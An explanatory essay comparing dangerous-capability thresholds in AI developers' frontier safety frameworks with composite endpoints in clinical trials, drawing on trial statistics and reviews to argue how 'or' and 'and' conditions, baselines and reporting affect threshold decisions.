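# Defining dangerous-capability thresholds for AI: lessons from composite endpoints in clinical trials

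## Capability thresholds, composite endpoints and how far they are alike

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes abilities that would make its models dangerous and names the safeguards each one requires. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time. The described level of ability is called a capability threshold, and the judgement that a model has reached it is called a crossing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

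Capability thresholds often have several parts. OpenAI's top level for biology joins two abilities with "or", so a model with either one meets it. Clinical trials have counted outcomes this way for decades. A heart trial may count a patient as having reached its outcome if the patient has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies of heart disease. Trialists call such an outcome a composite endpoint and each event in it a component, a word that also suits a single condition in a capability threshold. They have written extensively about which events to combine, how to word them, who should decide whether one took place, and how readers misinterpret the result, whereas AI developers began publishing thresholds only in 2023.

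### If this capability, then these safeguards

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates the rule with the concern that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, putting such weapons within reach of many more people. The developer first picks a "tripwire", in this case the ability to coach a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer then promises to release any model with that ability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the coaching. It also promises to store such a model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because a thief who has the weights can strip out any refusals the developer trained in.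 The developer neither releases nor stores the model until it can keep both promises.

Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political. People who expect dangerous AI very soon and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little more than some testing.

The hard part is testing whether the "if" condition has been met. The Carnegie example includes an ideal test, in which determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise try to make the weapon using the model and some basic equipment. A control group gets everything except the model, and the gap between the groups' results is the model's uplift. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because it would produce weapons. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, as most did in 2024, ask the model questions that are easier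 than the real job, so that a poor score suggests the model is far from the tripwire. But a poor score means little unless the testers tried hard to draw out the most the model can do, an effort called elicitation. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better prompt, more tools or some extra training.

Because the tests are approximate, a cautious developer acts before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" to flag that a model may reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. OpenAI has two levels for a different reason. Its "High" level requires safeguards before release, while its "Critical" level requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's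 first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of threshold in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). "Enabling capability thresholds" concern what a model can do, and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" concern whether the developer may go ahead once safeguards are in place.

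### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to the evaluation group METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The research institute GovAI gives the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Six companies that had made the Seoul commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a policy when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety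 Policies*. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve published policies.

Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice and is now partly a legal duty. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). New York and the European Union have their own requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

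Outside assessors are not especially impressed by developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large companies have fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

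The commitment to apply safeguards once a threshold is crossed has also loosened at Anthropic, the company that started the practice. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but it separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI thinks candour about this is better than a promise nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will take it as an excuse. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its rules too. In a post published the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical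 capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the breach and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

Anthropic also says it made the change because it found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the study ended. The company had a written definition and a good deal of evidence, but could not tell whether the evidence met the definition. Clinical trials are worth studying because trialists face the same problem whenever a patient's chest pain may or may not have been a heart attack.

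### Other kinds of threshold

Capability is one of several things a rule can be based on. The Frontier Model Forum compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under SB 53, for example, most duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have $500 million in annual revenue. Compute is easy to measure, but a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, so the Forum recommends compute as a first filter at best.

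A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a limit on the probability of catastrophic failures per flight hour. This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate how likely or how large a harm would be.

A developer sets an outcome threshold by identifying an intolerable result and scenarios that lead to it, then assessing whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta has taken this approach.

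A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Capability is only an indirect guide to risk, since much depends on who uses the model and how, but testers can measure it more directly than the probability of a catastrophe. Capability thresholds have become the most common type in the frameworks.

### Trials and their composites

*Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) includes among its examples the HOPE study, which tested the drug ramipril in people at high risk of heart disease. HOPE was a randomised trial, meaning that chance alone determined whether a patient got ramipril or a placebo. The two groups are called arms. Random assignment should make the arms similar at the start, so a later difference between them comes from the drug or from luck. HOPE was also double-blind, meaning that neither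 the patients nor the investigators knew which treatment each patient received. Blinding matters most when someone has to make a judgement, since a doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may be slower to recognise a heart attack. A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for it and usually arranges the funding.

An endpoint is the outcome a trial uses to measure a treatment's effect, and an event is one occurrence of that outcome in one patient. The main endpoint of the HOPE trial was a composite of heart attack, stroke and death from cardiovascular causes. In the ramipril arm, 651 patients (14%) had at least one event, compared with 826 (17.8%) in the placebo arm. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a relative risk of 0.79, so ramipril cut the risk by about a fifth. The result is easy to interpret because ramipril reduced the risk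 of each component by a similar proportion, with relative risks between 0.7 and 0.8.

Most composite endpoints count only each patient's first event, so a patient who has a heart attack in March and dies in June adds one to the total.

Trials combine events mainly so that they can enrol fewer patients and finish sooner. A trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, depends heavily on how many events it records, and a longer list of qualifying events yields more. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of all events and the investigators want the usual 80% chance of detecting that. If 6% of untreated patients have an event during the trial, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives roughly 5,600 patients in each arm. If a broader endpoint raises the event rate to HOPE's 17.8%, each arm needs only about 1,700. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues cite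 a review of publications from 1980 to 2005 in which the two most common arguments for composites were that they allow smaller trials and that they capture the net effect of a treatment.

### The correspondence

| Clinical trial | Capability threshold | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Component of a composite endpoint | Condition in a threshold | One item on a list joined by "or" |
| Event | Crossing | Someone compares evidence with a written definition and decides that it fits |
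| Sponsor | Developer | Pays for much of the evidence and has a stake in the answer |
| Adjudicator, who decides whether a reported event meets the definition | Reviewer, inside or outside the company | Applies the definition to a doubtful case |

An uplift study that randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without an AI model is a randomised trial, so trial terms such as arms, endpoints and relative risks apply to it directly. Other kinds of AI testing resemble clinical trials less closely.

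### Where the comparison weakens

A capability is what a model would do if someone used it well, but testers see only what it did when they used it. If a model produces no working exploit in testing, it may be incapable of producing one, or its testers may have been unskilled. This doubt rarely arises for an event such as a stroke, because a patient with no recorded stroke by the end of a well-run trial almost certainly did not have one. Trial methods for deciding whether a known event meets a definition therefore cover only part of the problem that reviewers of AI models face.

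The comparator also differs. Trials follow patients on the drug and patients on placebo over the same period, whereas most capability thresholds have no concurrent control group and measure a model against a baseline that somebody chose. OpenAI's High level for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Other developers measure what their model adds to everything already on the market, including rival models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which successive models each add a little risk and none crosses the threshold, while the total risk grows. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors ignore it.

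Trials also tolerate classification errors better than threshold decisions do, because they average over many patients. HOPE had about 4,650 patients in each arm. If its investigators had missed one real event in ten and recorded a false one for every hundredth patient who had none, equally in both arms, they would have misclassified more than a hundred patients per arm, but the relative risk would have moved only from 0.79 to 0.80. With false events in every tenth healthy patient instead, it would have been 0.87, making the drug look much weaker than it was. Random errors that fall evenly on both arms shrink an effect, on average, without reversing it. Errors that favour one arm can distort the result more, and blinding guards against those. A threshold decision classifies a single model, so there is no averaging to limit the effect of a mistake. If reviewers wrongly clear one dangerous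 model in ten, that model is released without its safeguards. Methods accurate enough for a trial may therefore be inadequate for threshold decisions.

The word "or" also has a different purpose in each setting. In a trial, it raises the number of events and so the statistical power. In a threshold, it is a precaution, because a model may become dangerous by more than one route and "or" makes any one of them enough to trigger safeguards. It also makes false alarms more likely. If reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly finding each of three conditions met, and their errors are independent, they have a 27% chance of declaring a false crossing. A developer or regulator may reasonably accept this, since an unneeded safeguard does less harm than a missing one. Joining conditions with "and" makes missed crossings more likely instead. If reviewers have a 10% chance of overlooking each of two required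 conditions, again independently, they will miss 19% of real crossings. Composite endpoints by definition contain no "and", so the evidence about them applies mainly to conditions joined by "or". A better comparison for "and" is the written definition of a single event such as a heart attack, which can require an abnormal blood test together with other signs.

Finally, trial sponsors and AI developers tend to want opposite results. A sponsor usually hopes for a difference between the arms. A developer may well hope that its model does not cross a threshold, because crossing one brings expensive safeguards, delay and, under OpenAI's Critical level, possibly a halt to development. Random errors in recording heart attacks hide the benefit that a sponsor wants to show, so the sponsor has a reason to pay for careful records. Half-hearted elicitation makes a model look less capable, which benefits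 the developer, at least until something goes wrong. Developers do not always act on this incentive. Anthropic, for example, reports that it put safeguards in place when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Medicine's nearest equivalent is the noninferiority trial, which tries to show that one treatment is not meaningfully worse than another. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues describe one, CRISTAL, which compared aspirin with the anticoagulant enoxaparin for preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements. In such trials, too, imprecise measurement tends to help whoever hopes to find no difference.

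## How trialists choose what to combine

Investigators begin with the question a trial has to answer and then look for an outcome that would answer it. European, Japanese and American regulators agreed common rules for this through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Under these rules, a trial should generally have only one primary outcome, the one that gives the most convincing evidence about its main objective. The investigators write that outcome and their reason for choosing it into the protocol, the plan they finish before the trial begins.

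Trialists also have to define the endpoint exactly. ICH gives the example of mortality, which is too vague on its own. Investigators could compare the proportion of patients still alive at a fixed date or survival times over the whole trial, and the two comparisons can give different results.

Trialists next choose which events to include. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) write in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* that a useful outcome reflects the disease and the treatment's intended effect, matters to patients, and is easy to measure and hard to bias. Death is the hardest to bias, since people seldom disagree about whether it has happened. Readmission to hospital is nearly as easy to confirm, but it depends partly on a doctor's decision to admit. The number of heart attacks counted depends on which definition the investigators use, even though a heart attack seems objective.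 Combining several such events in one endpoint can compound these problems.

Under ICH guidance, investigators fall back on a composite endpoint when they cannot choose a single measurement. They must then specify in the protocol how they will combine the measurements.

### Reasons to combine

Trialists usually combine outcomes because too few patients die to test a treatment on deaths alone. In the control group of GISSI-1, a 1986 heart attack trial, 13% of patients died in hospital. Dayan and colleagues calculate that a trial would have needed 3,028 patients to show a 30% reduction from that level with 90% power. By 1993 better treatment had brought mortality down to 6.3%, and the same calculation gives 6,276 patients. Both trials would record 338 deaths. To show a more realistic 10% reduction from 6.3%, a trial would need 63,282 patients.

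A composite endpoint is one of several options for a trial that cannot recruit enough people. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) suggest it in *Statistical primer*, alongside pooling patients with other centres. Noordzij, Tripepi and colleagues (2010) point out in *Sample size calculations* that investigators can also recruit patients at higher risk or follow them for longer.

Sometimes no single outcome is the obvious choice. A new heart treatment might prevent deaths, strokes or heart attacks, and nobody knows beforehand which. If the investigators test each outcome separately and accept success on any of them, a useless treatment is more likely to pass by chance. With four independent tests at the usual 5% level, it has a 19% chance of passing at least one. A composite needs only one test, so the risk stays at 5%.

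Events can also compete, meaning that one can prevent another. In a trial that counts only strokes, a treatment that kills patients could appear to prevent strokes, because patients who die early cannot go on to have one. Adding death to the endpoint solves this problem, but events left out of an endpoint can still compete with those in it. In a trial of cardiovascular events, for example, a patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a cardiovascular event. The standard survival calculation treats such patients as if they had left the study, and in a worked example by Dayan and colleagues this raises the estimated five-year rate of cardiovascular death from 21% to 29%.

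The last and weakest of the four common reasons is to measure a treatment's net effect when it helps in one way and harms in another. In SYNTAX, a trial that compared heart bypass surgery with stents, 12.4% of surgery patients and 17.8% of stent patients died or had a stroke, a heart attack or a repeat procedure within a year. Surgery did better overall, but stent patients had only a quarter of the risk of stroke and more than twice the risk of a repeat procedure. The combined rate measures net benefit only for someone who considers a stroke and a repeat procedure equally bad. A related practice is to use a doctor's overall rating of a treatment's usefulness as the primary outcome. ICH advises against this because a treatment that does little good but has few side effects can score as well as one that works.

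### Three tests for a component

*Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2005) gives the best-known tests for a composite: whether its components matter about equally to patients, whether they happen about equally often, and whether the treatment is likely to reduce each by a similar proportion. The paper was written for doctors reading finished trials, but investigators can apply the same tests before a trial begins.

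Importance to patients matters most. If patients regard every component as equally bad, it hardly matters which ones the treatment prevents, and the other two tests matter much less. Patients almost never see the components that way, so trialists have to judge how much they differ in importance. One trial of aspirin around the time of neck artery surgery combined death with stroke, which many patients consider nearly as bad. A trial in chronic lung disease combined death and mechanical ventilation with a short course of steroids, which most patients would consider trivial by comparison.

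The components of a composite endpoint should occur at similar rates, because the most common one dominates the total. In HOPE, the ramipril trial, the rates were reasonably similar. In its placebo arm, 8.1% of patients died of cardiovascular causes, 12.3% had a heart attack and 4.9% had a stroke.

For the last test, investigators need a biological reason to expect similar effects on each component. The CAPRIE investigators, who compared aspirin with clopidogrel in people at risk of blocked arteries, argued that stroke, heart attack and vascular death have similar causes, and cited a pooled analysis of 142 earlier trials. But such an argument doesn't guarantee that the effects will be similar. The same argument supported the endpoint of LIFE, which compared two blood pressure drugs, losartan and atenolol. Patients on losartan had 25% fewer strokes and 11% fewer cardiovascular deaths, but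 7% more heart attacks. Montori and colleagues conclude that doctors should look at LIFE's components separately.

The TIME trial fails all three tests. Investigators assigned 301 patients aged 75 or over, whose chest pain had not responded to drugs, to either better drug treatment or an invasive strategy of examining the heart's arteries and reopening them where possible. The endpoint combined death, heart attack and hospital admission, and it occurred in 64.2% of the drug group and 25.5% of the invasive group. The invasive group had 78 fewer admissions and six fewer heart attacks, but five more deaths. The investigators had expected more early deaths with the invasive strategy, so they had no reason to expect similar effects on all three components.

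Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues give an example of a composite that passes. A trial of when to replace intravenous catheters counted either inflammation of the vein or leakage into the surrounding tissue. The two are hard to tell apart and have related causes, and after either one a nurse has to replace the catheter. The investigators gave these reasons for combining them.

### What the regulators ask for

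The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives sponsors nonbinding advice in its current guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The FDA accepts composites as a way to reach adequate power and asks sponsors to choose the components carefully. It considers the overall result a fair summary of a drug's effect when the components are of reasonably similar clinical importance. If they are not, and the drug mainly prevents the least important one, the result misrepresents the benefit. A drug could even make the most serious component more common while the overall result improves.

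The FDA considers it "always necessary" to examine the components of a composite endpoint and wants the study report to include results for each one. In 1998, ICH said only that investigators "may sometimes" analyse components separately. According to Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues, European regulators add the condition that the treatment should at least not worsen the more important components.

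Investigators who combine events because each is too rare to test alone will usually have too few of each to test separately afterwards. The FDA therefore treats most component results as descriptive, to help readers understand the overall finding. A sponsor who wants to claim that a drug reduces deaths has to plan that test in advance and account for the added chance of a false positive.

### The cost of a component that does not respond

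Noordzij and colleagues give the simplest formula for the size of a trial whose outcome each patient either has or does not have:

n = (a + b)² × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / x²

Here n is the number of patients in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who have the event in the two arms, q₁ and q₂ are the proportions who do not, and x is the difference between p₁ and p₂. The values of a and b depend on how much error the investigators will accept. Setting a at 1.96 gives a two-sided 5% level, so a treatment with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to help or harm. Setting b at 0.84 gives 80% power. With these values, (a + b)² is 7.84.

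Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 4% to 3%. Then p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0675. Dividing by 0.01² gives 675, and multiplying by 7.84 gives 5,292 patients per arm. Now suppose the endpoint also includes a non-fatal event that happens to another 8% of untreated patients.

| Outcome | Control arm | Treated arm | p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths alone | 4% | 3% | 0.0675 | about 5,290 |
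| Composite, if both components fall by a quarter | 12% | 9% | 0.1875 | about 1,630 |
| Composite, if only deaths fall | 12% | 11% | 0.2035 | about 15,950 |

If the treatment works equally well on both components, a trial using the composite needs less than a third as many patients as one that counts deaths alone. If the treatment reduces only deaths, the composite trial needs three times as many patients, even though the treatment saves the same number of lives. This is because about eight in every hundred patients in both arms have the non-fatal event, and chance variation in their number obscures the small fall in deaths.

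Investigators choose the size of a trial before they know which row describes their treatment. If they expect the middle row and enrol 1,630 patients per arm, but the treatment affects only deaths, they have about a 14% chance of detecting an effect with the composite, compared with about 34% if they had tested deaths alone in the same patients. Adding an event can still be worthwhile if the treatment reduces it less than it reduces deaths. In this example, the composite has the same chance of detecting an effect as deaths alone if the treatment prevents about 9% of the non-fatal events.

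The dilution also makes the measured effect smaller. *Optimization of the MACE endpoint composition to increase power* explains that the relative risk for a composite is an average of the relative risks for its components, weighted by how often each occurs. Here deaths have a relative risk of 0.75 and a weight of one third, while the unaffected event has a relative risk of 1 and a weight of two thirds. The composite's relative risk is therefore 0.92, so a treatment that prevents a quarter of deaths shows only an 8% reduction in events.

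### When only the first event counts

Because most composites count only a patient's first event, a death that follows a hospital admission disappears from the main analysis.

Trials that count only each patient's first event often ignore deaths that follow a hospital admission. EMPEROR-Preserved tested empagliflozin in about 6,000 patients with heart failure, and its endpoint was cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure. At least one of these events occurred in 415 patients on the drug and 511 on placebo. Of the 463 patients who died of cardiovascular causes, 148 (32%) had already been admitted for heart failure. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The win ratio in cardiology trials* that the primary analysis ignored those 148 deaths.

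The timing of events can distort the result further. Most such trials report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two arms have their first event over time, so an early event counts for more than a late one. Dayan and colleagues imagine a trial with 91 patients in each arm and 49 events in each. The control arm's events are all hospital admissions in the first 50 days, and the treated arm's are all deaths after day 100. The hazard ratio is 0.68, which favours the treatment but falls just short of statistical significance, even though more than half the treated patients died.

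Counting only each patient's first event leaves out deaths that follow an earlier event, such as a readmission, and those deaths can just as easily be evidence for a treatment. In PARTNER, which tested a heart valve delivered by catheter, 61 of the 144 deaths came after a readmission, and 42 of those 61 were in the control arm. Leaving them out made the valve's effect on survival harder to see.

The simplest remedy is to count each type of event separately, including those that occur after a patient's first event. The FDA recommends this and uses a kidney trial, RENAAL, to explain why a breakdown of first events is not enough. In RENAAL, 52% of first events were a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Another 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died is counted only in the 52%.

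A more thorough remedy is the win ratio, which Pocock and colleagues helped to develop. Investigators rank the components, with death at the top, and compare every treated patient with every control patient. Whoever lived longer wins the pair. If neither died while both were under observation, whoever stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if neither went into hospital, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs won by treated patients divided by the number they lost. In EMPEROR-Preserved it was 1.25, but 75.6% of pairs were ties, which the ratio leaves out. Because leaving out ties can make a small benefit look large, Pocock and colleagues recommend also reporting the difference between the percentages of wins and losses, which was 1.9 percentage points in EMPEROR-Preserved.

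### Reasons for the conditions in a capability threshold

The catheter trial is a better model than most heart trials for the "or" in a capability threshold, which is a precaution and not a way to collect more events. The trial's investigators combined two events because either one meant that the catheter had failed. Similarly, two conditions belong in one capability threshold if either ability alone would make the model dangerous enough to need the same safeguards. A developer can record that reason beside the threshold, as investigators do in a protocol, and state what harm each condition is meant to prevent, so that anyone who later has to judge a doubtful case knows what the condition is for.

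The test of similar importance applies to AI thresholds almost unchanged. If one condition describes a much more serious ability than the other, a single set of safeguards will be too strict for the milder ability or too weak for the more serious one. The test of similar effect also applies, with the safeguard in place of the treatment. If a filter that blocks dangerous questions works well against one ability but hardly at all against the other, the two need separate thresholds.

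Frequency has only a loose equivalent in AI thresholds, since a threshold decision concerns one model. But if models are likely to meet one condition long before the other, the easier condition will determine when safeguards begin, and the developer may then have little reason to keep testing for the harder one. A more serious ability could go unnoticed after the developer has declared the threshold crossed, much as a trial that counts only each patient's first event misses a death after a hospital admission. Developers could easily copy the remedy used in trials by reporting a finding for every condition and continuing to test for the rest after a model has met one.

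Trialists who pool events into one composite endpoint avoid the extra false positives that come with several tests. This advantage does not carry over to AI capability thresholds when reviewers judge each condition separately.

Conditions joined with "and" are closer to what the FDA calls co-primary endpoints, where a drug has to succeed on every one. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent endpoints, it has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The FDA accepts this loss of power where an effect on one feature of a disease would not be enough. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. A developer who writes "and" into a threshold similarly accepts a higher risk of missing a crossing, and should be able to explain why a model with only one of the abilities would not be dangerous enough to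 need the safeguards.

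## What happens when the components are unequal

Investigators often ignore the advice to combine only events of similar importance, and treatments tend to work least well against the most serious events. Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues measured both tendencies in 114 heart trials from six leading journals (*Problems with use of composite endpoints in cardiovascular trials*, 2007). Eleven doctors sorted 72 kinds of event into five grades by importance to patients. The reviewers then calculated how often control-group patients had events of each grade and how well the treatments prevented them.

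| Grade | Example | Median rate in control groups | Average relative risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death from any cause | 3.3% | 0.92 |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Major | Other non-fatal heart attack | 3.7% | 0.85 |
| Moderate | Procedure to reopen an artery | 12.3% | 0.75 |
| Minor | Chest pain of unstated severity | 8.0% | 0.67 |

On average, treatments prevented 8% of deaths and a third of minor events. The figure for deaths is fairly reliable because it comes from 93 trials, but the figure for minor events comes from only nine and could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 51%.

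More than half of the 114 composites mixed fatal or critical events with moderate or minor ones. For 46 of these, the reviewers had enough data to rebuild the endpoint in steps, starting with the most severe events. With only fatal and critical events, the median event rate in the control groups was 2.5%. Adding major events raised it to 8.7%, and adding the rest raised it to 21.7%. The median reduction in risk also grew with each step, from 13% to 17% to 24%. Of the 46 composites, 27 showed a statistically significant effect, but only seven of those remained significant without the moderate and minor events. Part of that drop is due to lost power, since any trial's estimate becomes less precise when more than half its events are removed, but lost power does not explain why the measured benefit grew as milder events were added.

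*Composite outcomes in randomized trials*, an earlier review by Freemantle, Calvert and colleagues (2003), looked at deaths alone. It covered 167 trials with 300,276 patients, all with death from any cause as part of the main composite. The composite showed a significant effect in 79 trials, but 60 of these, about three quarters, showed no significant effect on deaths. Many of the 60 were probably too small to show one. In six other trials, only deaths showed a significant effect. The reviewers criticized the trial reports because they tended to imply that the composite result applied to each component.

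### How "or" turns into "and"

In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) reviewed 40 trials from 2008 that used composite outcomes, with 110,080 patients in total. Two reviewers who had not seen the results picked the most important component of each composite, always choosing death if it was included. In 28 trials the components differed clearly in importance, and 20 of those trials combined death with hospital admission or a procedure that requires it. Only one report included a good reason for the choice of components, and it described a catheter trial with the same endpoint as the one discussed earlier.

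Sixteen trials found a significant effect on the composite but not on its most important component. In 11 of them, the abstract's conclusion wrongly implied an effect on that component too. Two of the 11 listed the components with "and", and the other nine used a collective name, such as "major cardiovascular events". Both mistakes are easy to make. For example, a writer might change the awkward "The drug reduced death or chest pain" to "The drug reduced death and chest pain", which is a much stronger claim because it means the drug reduced both.

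Ferreira-González and colleagues give an example of how impressive a composite result can sound. In a trial of 120 patients, gamma radiation for blocked heart bypass grafts reduced a composite of cardiac death, large heart attack and repeat procedures. There were 43 events in the placebo arm and 22 in the radiation arm, but deaths and heart attacks made up only six of the 43 and five of the 22. The trial therefore showed that radiation prevents repeat procedures, but gave little evidence that it prevents deaths or heart attacks.

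In one of the 40 trials that Cordoba and colleagues reviewed, the drug significantly reduced the combined rate of death and non-fatal heart attack but significantly increased deaths.

Only 24 of the 40 reports gave reliable figures for the composite and all its components, so readers often could not check the results for themselves. One report listed deaths only when they were the patient's first event. A long list of components also lets researchers pick a favourable combination. Nine outcomes can form 502 composites of two or more, and about 25 of those would reach significance by chance if the treatment had no effect.

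A developer can mislead in the same way when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a threshold covers any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen or help an expert design a new one, and testers find only that a model can do the first. If the developer says that the model "has reached the biology threshold", many readers will assume that it can do both, or at least the worse of the two. A statement that a model is below the threshold is easier to interpret. Because the conditions are joined by "or", it means that the model meets none of them, provided that the developer tested them all. In a trial, finding no effect on the composite doesn't show that there was no effect on each component, because a fall in one can cancel a rise in another.

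### Rosiglitazone and the DREAM trial

The DREAM trial tested whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, could prevent diabetes in people at high risk. Investigators in 21 countries randomly assigned 5,269 adults with raised blood sugar to the drug or a placebo and followed them for a median of three years. The primary endpoint was a new diagnosis of diabetes or death from any cause. In *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients*, the DREAM Trial Investigators (2006) explain that they included death because people who die might develop diabetes at a different rate from those who survive.

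The endpoint occurred in 306 people on rosiglitazone (11.6%) and 686 on placebo (26.0%). The table shows the result for each component. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of hazard ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | People affected, both arms | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 992 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
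| Diabetes | 938 | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Death | 63 | 0.91 | 0.55 to 1.49 |

Of the 992 people counted, only 54 died without developing diabetes, and another nine developed diabetes and also died. The trial provides very little evidence about whether rosiglitazone affects survival, because the results are consistent with anything from nearly halving deaths to raising them by half.

A large increase in deaths on rosiglitazone would hardly have changed the composite result. If 30 more people in that arm had died, roughly doubling its deaths, and none of them had already developed diabetes, the event rate would have risen from 11.6% to about 12.8%, still less than half the rate on placebo.

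The investigators nevertheless concluded that the drug "substantially reduces the risk of diabetes or death by 60%". This describes the composite accurately, but *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs* (Montori, Isley and Guyatt, 2007) calls it a mistake to see the trial that way and recommends speaking of a 62% reduction in diabetes. The paper also rejects the apparent reason for including death, a fear that the drug might seem to prevent diabetes by killing people first. The arms differed by 380 events and only 63 people died, too few to explain the difference. Including death barely changed the estimate, but it made the conclusion misleading by attaching the word "death" to a result about blood sugar.

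Heart failure, which was not part of the composite, developed in 14 people on rosiglitazone and two on placebo. The investigators estimated that treating 1,000 people for three years would keep about 144 of them below the blood sugar level that defines diabetes and would cause heart failure in four or five of the 1,000. Because rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar directly, the 144 may stay below that level only while they take it. The investigators planned to retest participants after taking them off the drug.

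### The case for composites

Defenders of composites can point out that the alternative is often no trial at all, because a trial that counts only deaths may need tens of thousands of patients. Some of the newer evidence is also more favorable to composites than the older reviews were.

*Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* reviewed 194 trials from 2012 to 2022, of which 39% used a composite. These trials had a median of 409 participants, compared with 584 in the others, and found significant effects about as often (19.7% and 17.8%). In intensive care, composites seem to have made trials smaller without producing many dubious successes. But they were no easier to interpret. Of the trials with a composite, only 43% had consistent effects across all components, and barely half were explicitly reported as using one.

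*Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials* compared the effect on the composite with the effect on deaths in 91 trials from 2019 and 2020. The two effects differed by more than chance would readily explain in 23 trials. The composite understated the effect on deaths in 17 of those, and the two effects were in opposite directions in the other six. No composite significantly overstated the effect on deaths.

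This finding is compatible with that of Ferreira-González and colleagues, because the two reviews used different methods. When a trial has few deaths, its estimate of the effect on mortality is so uncertain that even a large overstatement may not be statistically significant. The 2007 review avoided that problem by pooling 93 trials. Taken together, the reviews most likely mean that composites overstate the benefit on average, but that single trials can seldom prove it. The six reversals are harder to excuse. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, which covers eight kidney trials, found that the mismatch varied considerably between trials and depended on which serious outcome the reviewers compared with the composite.

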